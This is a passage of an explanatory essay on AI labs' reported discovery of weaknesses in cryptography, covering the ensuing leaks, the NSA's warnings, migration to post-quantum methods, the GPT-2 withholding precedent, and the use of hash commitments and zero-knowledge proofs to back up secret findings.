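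Drake blamed accidental leaks from a review circle that was too large and used Slack, a workplace chat service, instead of encrypted messages. The size of the circle probably mattered more than the software, because encryption cannot stop a participant from posting a hint. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* mentions vague posts by lab employees and researchers who said they had seen the findings.

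The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had an early copy, publicly assured people on Monday that the result did not affect Bitcoin or Ethereum. The next day he asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left the reassurance to "random folks like me", according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). His complaint was fair, because Anthropic could have said on the Friday that it would soon publish theoretical work on lattices that left deployed systems safe. OpenSSL's 2016 warning had similarly named the software and the date without revealing the flaws. Such a notice from Anthropic would have gained a rival researcher three days at most.

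However, such a notice would have reassured people about only one of two secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI had also found weaknesses in cryptography that was in use, and outsiders could not tell which secret a hint referred to. Aaronson's first prediction, which included attacks on deployed systems, looked exaggerated when the lattice papers appeared, but much less so two days later. Sangfor's researchers had similarly mistaken two Windows printing flaws for one.

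Bitcoin's price suggests that investors worried more about the second secret. Bitcoin's signatures use elliptic curves, which the lattice papers did not address. The price closed near $59,600 on 1 December, the day after Anthropic published, but had fallen by more than a quarter, to about $43,200, by the afternoon of 5 December. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the companies' joint statement raised the price by about $1,400 within three minutes, but that the gain disappeared within hours. Other events may have contributed to the fall.

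### The findings the labs kept secret

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) dates the private talks between the AI labs and the government to the summer of 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. This alarmed officials at the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and breaks other countries' codes.

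The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the agency made the request before the rumours began and wanted any further work confined to a small team in close contact with it. In mid-November OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, reportedly told staff to stop using its AI systems on problems whose solutions could break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". VandeHei could not establish whether every lab agreed to pause.

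The companies ended their silence on Saturday 5 December with a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI each posted. They said that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, and that the companies had promptly reported them to the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose. They also said that the findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish the methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were strengthening their models' safeguards to stop users getting help with new attacks on common cryptography.

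The two labs did not name an affected algorithm or say whether they had found the same weaknesses. If they found the same ones within a few months of each other, a third lab could probably find them too. If they found different ones, many more may remain undiscovered.

The best outside confirmation comes from Ollie Whitehouse, technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed. He said the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). The findings did not compromise RSA-2048, the version of RSA that many websites use, two people familiar with them told the Financial Times.

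### Two government warnings on one day

The government had published two notices on 2 December. In one, the NSA told operators of military and intelligence systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Slashdot's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) quotes the agency's statement that the AI companies' discoveries, "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing", presented "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In the other notice, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director wrote that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned.

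Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Both can be true, since a threat may be significant without being immediate. The NSA was also including quantum computers in the danger and addressing people who must keep secrets for decades, while the joint notice was for everyone. The wording is still uncomfortable, because an attack that worked today against a few valuable targets would be immediate but not widespread. The labs similarly denied an immediate threat "to the public". Nothing public suggests that anyone has such an attack, but the denials do not rule it out.

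Readers searched the NSA's technical guidance for clues. In it, the NSA told operators to find and remove several unapproved methods, including some that secure websites and cryptocurrencies, and accepted 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. On 3 December, Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a common elliptic curve. These steps do not establish that elliptic curves are the problem. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the guidance does not describe the listed methods as broken, and that the NSA already did not allow any of them on national security systems. Elliptic curves are also vulnerable to future quantum computers, which is reason enough to replace them.

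The early mitigation advice for PHP2Shell created the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Defenders need to know what to replace first, but attackers can use any useful answer to work out where to look.

### Why migration has to replace a patch

A programmer can patch a program that uses cryptography incorrectly, but a weakness in the mathematics affects even the programs that use the method correctly. The remedy is to migrate to another method. Both ends of a connection have to support the new method, so a bank must keep the old one available until its customers' browsers, cash machines and business partners can use the new one. Larger RSA keys may reduce the risk in the meantime.

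Some devices can't switch to a new cryptographic method. A chip may check the signature on its software with a method built into its hardware, so an owner who wants a new method has to buy a new device. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* lists hardware replacement among the steps the NSA expects. It also lists an inventory of every place where an organisation relies on cryptography, and many organisations don't have one.

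The review group recommended hybrids, which combine two methods based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. It also advised building systems whose cryptography can be replaced quickly. This is sensible advice after a month in which the replacement for the old methods turned out to have a theoretical weakness.

Migrating to a better encryption method cannot protect messages that someone has already recorded. When two computers agree on a key, an eavesdropper can store the public part of their exchange together with the encrypted message. Anyone who later learns to reverse the mathematics can work out the key from the recording and read the message. Cancelling the old key does not help either, because the eavesdropper can decrypt the recording without anyone's permission. Microsoft had the same problem with files that people might have downloaded before it cancelled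 its access token.

The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted traffic for this purpose, a practice that Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* calls "harvest now, decrypt later". Suppose a hospital sends records that must stay private for x years and needs y years to migrate, and that a practical attack arrives in z years. Some records will be exposed too soon if

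x + y > z,

a condition that cryptographers call Mosca's inequality. With invented figures of 30 years of privacy, a migration that ends in 2030 and an attack in 2036, a record sent in 2029 should have stayed private until 2059. An eavesdropper who kept it could read it 23 years early.

Signatures are different because someone who learns to forge them in 2036 can't go back and log in to a bank in 2029. A timely migration therefore protects a login system almost completely.

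### GPT-2, withheld for nine months

OpenAI had tried withholding before. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. It released only a version with 124 million weights. It kept back the full model, which had 1.5 billion, along with the training data and training code, because it feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam and phishing. It released versions with 355 million weights in May and 774 million in August, and the full model on 5 November. Meanwhile it gave research partners early access and watched for misuse.

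Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced a replica of OpenAI's model in June but decided not to release it. On 22 August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, published their own model with 1.5 billion weights. They estimated that repeating their work would cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, and argued that since many people could do so, releasing the model would help researchers build defences. By November OpenAI had not convinced others that secrecy could last, and a model of the full size had been public for 75 days.

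When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. This could mean that the fear was exaggerated, or that the warning and delay gave people time to prepare. The delay can't fully explain the lack of evidence, because anyone determined to misuse such a model could have used the replica or OpenAI's own smaller versions. OpenAI did learn from the delay. For example, it built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, and judged that this was not accurate enough to rely on alone.

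Replicating GPT-2 was easy because OpenAI had described the model's design and the kind of data it used, so the replicators mainly needed money. The cryptography findings should be harder to reproduce, since the labs have not named a method or even a target. The stakes are also higher, because a false news story can be corrected, while medical records cannot be made private again once someone has decrypted them. The GPT-2 case is therefore a good warning that secrecy may not last long, but much weaker evidence that withholding is unnecessary.

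### How much time would secrecy buy?

The case for withholding is that everyone needs time to migrate. If the labs published a practical method tomorrow, attackers could start using it within days, while most organisations would need years to respond. Secrecy also protects messages that have already been recorded, which migration cannot do. This makes secrecy more valuable here than in a software embargo, but it also leaves no obvious point at which to end it. PHP could publish everything once its users had a fix, but even if the labs waited until the whole internet had migrated, publication would still expose every old recording that mattered.

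Whether others will find the same weaknesses matters at least as much as it did for Linux, where maintainers argued over how soon a second finder would appear. The labs wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs". The table shows the chance that a withheld weakness is still secret when different organisations are due to finish, if there is a 20% chance each year that someone hostile finds it. The 20% is an invented figure. The federal dates come from a presidential order of June 2026, as Matishak and Martin report them.

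| Migration target | Years from December 2026 | Chance of remaining secret |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems, first half of 2027 | 0.5 | 89% |
| Key agreement on the most important federal systems, 2030 | 4 | 41% |
| Signatures on those systems, 2031 | 5 | 33% |
| All federal agencies, 2035 | 9 | 13% |

On these assumptions, secrecy would protect the two companies well but the slowest organisations poorly. Britain also expects large organisations to finish migrating only by 2035. The true rate could be much lower for a discovery that needed an unreleased model and a lot of computing, or higher if several labs are already close. Either way, unless the warning makes people migrate faster, the period of secrecy will end before most of them are ready.

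Theft would end the secrecy sooner, and VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. He adds that the labs are responsible for their own security. A small team that writes little down is easier to protect than 21 reviewers on Slack. But the models that made the discovery could presumably make it again, so the labs have to guard the models as well as the notes.

Those who favour publication start from the premise that a cryptographic system earns trust when many capable people have tried to break it and failed. Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that such stress-testing strengthens cryptography, and the labs cited the essay in their joint statement to defend their research. The argument supports looking for weaknesses better than it supports keeping them secret. If slowing research won't stop adversaries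 from making similar discoveries, as the labs wrote, then withholding the results won't stop them for long either. The labs' position is still coherent if they want only a head start, but they have not said how long it should be.

Outside experts also can't check whether the attack is less serious than the labs believe, or whether a small change would defeat it. Open discussion can help find such changes. NPR reported that a relatively simple change to lattice methods could block Anthropic's published attack. Secrecy leaves the assessment to the labs and to agencies such as the NSA, which might want to use an unpublished weakness in its own code-breaking. The NSA's advice to migrate counts against that suspicion, since foreign users who followed it would make their messages harder to read.

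The unequal warning is harder to excuse. Anthropic and OpenAI know which of their systems to replace first and are finishing the critical ones early, while a hospital or a small software company has to treat every older method as equally suspect. The Rupture Brief complains that each operator must judge alone whether the labs' deadline applies to it. An organisation with enough money can migrate fully without knowing which algorithm is weak, but most have to choose what to replace this year.

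Withholding the method seems right for now, because publishing it would help attackers immediately and defenders only slowly. But the labs and the government should tell everyone which kinds of cryptography to replace first, as soon as they can do so without making the attack easy to find. They should also set a date to review the secrecy. Naming a family as broad as elliptic curves would reveal little, since mathematicians and AI labs are already studying it. If the attack depends on one unusual property of one algorithm, naming that algorithm could reveal much more, and a longer silence would be justified.

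### Proving a finding without publishing it

The simplest cryptographic way to back up a secret claim is a hash commitment. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string or to find another text that produces the same string. A researcher can publish the hash of a paper today and the paper itself in five years. Anyone can then hash the paper, check that the result matches the published hash and confirm that the paper existed when the hash was published.

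During the rumours about Anthropic, Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, posted a hash of the lattice paper's title on 29 November. He said he had been briefed on the paper. By 7:10 the next morning somebody had worked out the title without needing to break the hash function. A title is short and uses predictable words, so a computer can hash possible titles until one matches. At a billion guesses a second, it can test ten million titles in a hundredth of a second.

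The usual protection is to add a long random number, called a salt, to the text before hashing it, and to reveal both later. With a salt of 128 random bits there are

2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸

possibilities for every title. A computer that tried a billion billion each second would need about ten trillion years to go through them. A hash with a salt reveals nothing useful about the paper, but it also does not show that the paper is correct. Someone could commit to nonsense.

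A zero-knowledge proof can convince a sceptic that a claim is true without revealing why. Goldwasser helped invent the idea in the 1980s. Suppose Alice publishes two numbers, N and v, and claims to know a secret number s whose square leaves remainder v on division by N. Finding such a number is as hard as factoring N, so Bob cannot work it out for himself. They repeat these steps:

1. Alice picks a random number r and sends Bob x, the remainder of r² on division by N.
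2. Bob tosses a coin and asks for either r or the product rs.
3. Bob squares the answer. The remainder should equal that of x if he asked for r, and that of xv if he asked for rs.

If Alice does not know s, she can prepare for one of Bob's questions but not for both, so he catches her half the time. The chance that she passes 20 rounds by luck is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Bob learns nothing about s, because each answer on its own looks like a random number. He would learn s only if he got both answers for the same r, so Alice picks a new r every time.

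In principle the same approach works for any mathematical proof that a computer can check. A lab with a proof in Lean, a language for writing such proofs, could show that the proof passes the checker while keeping every line secret. For long proofs this may take a lot of computation. The lab would also have to publish the exact theorem, which here would mean naming the algorithm and the speed of the attack. Calif's deleted video revealed less about PHP2Shell than the theorem would reveal about the attack.

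A lab with a practical attack could demonstrate it more simply. Independent cryptographers could create a new key for the test, and the lab could return the matching private key. Anthropic and OpenAI apparently can't do this yet, if VandeHei is right that they have not broken encryption. They could still publish a salted hash of their findings, which would let them prove later when they knew about the weaknesses without disclosing the dates now. Their joint statement did not include one.
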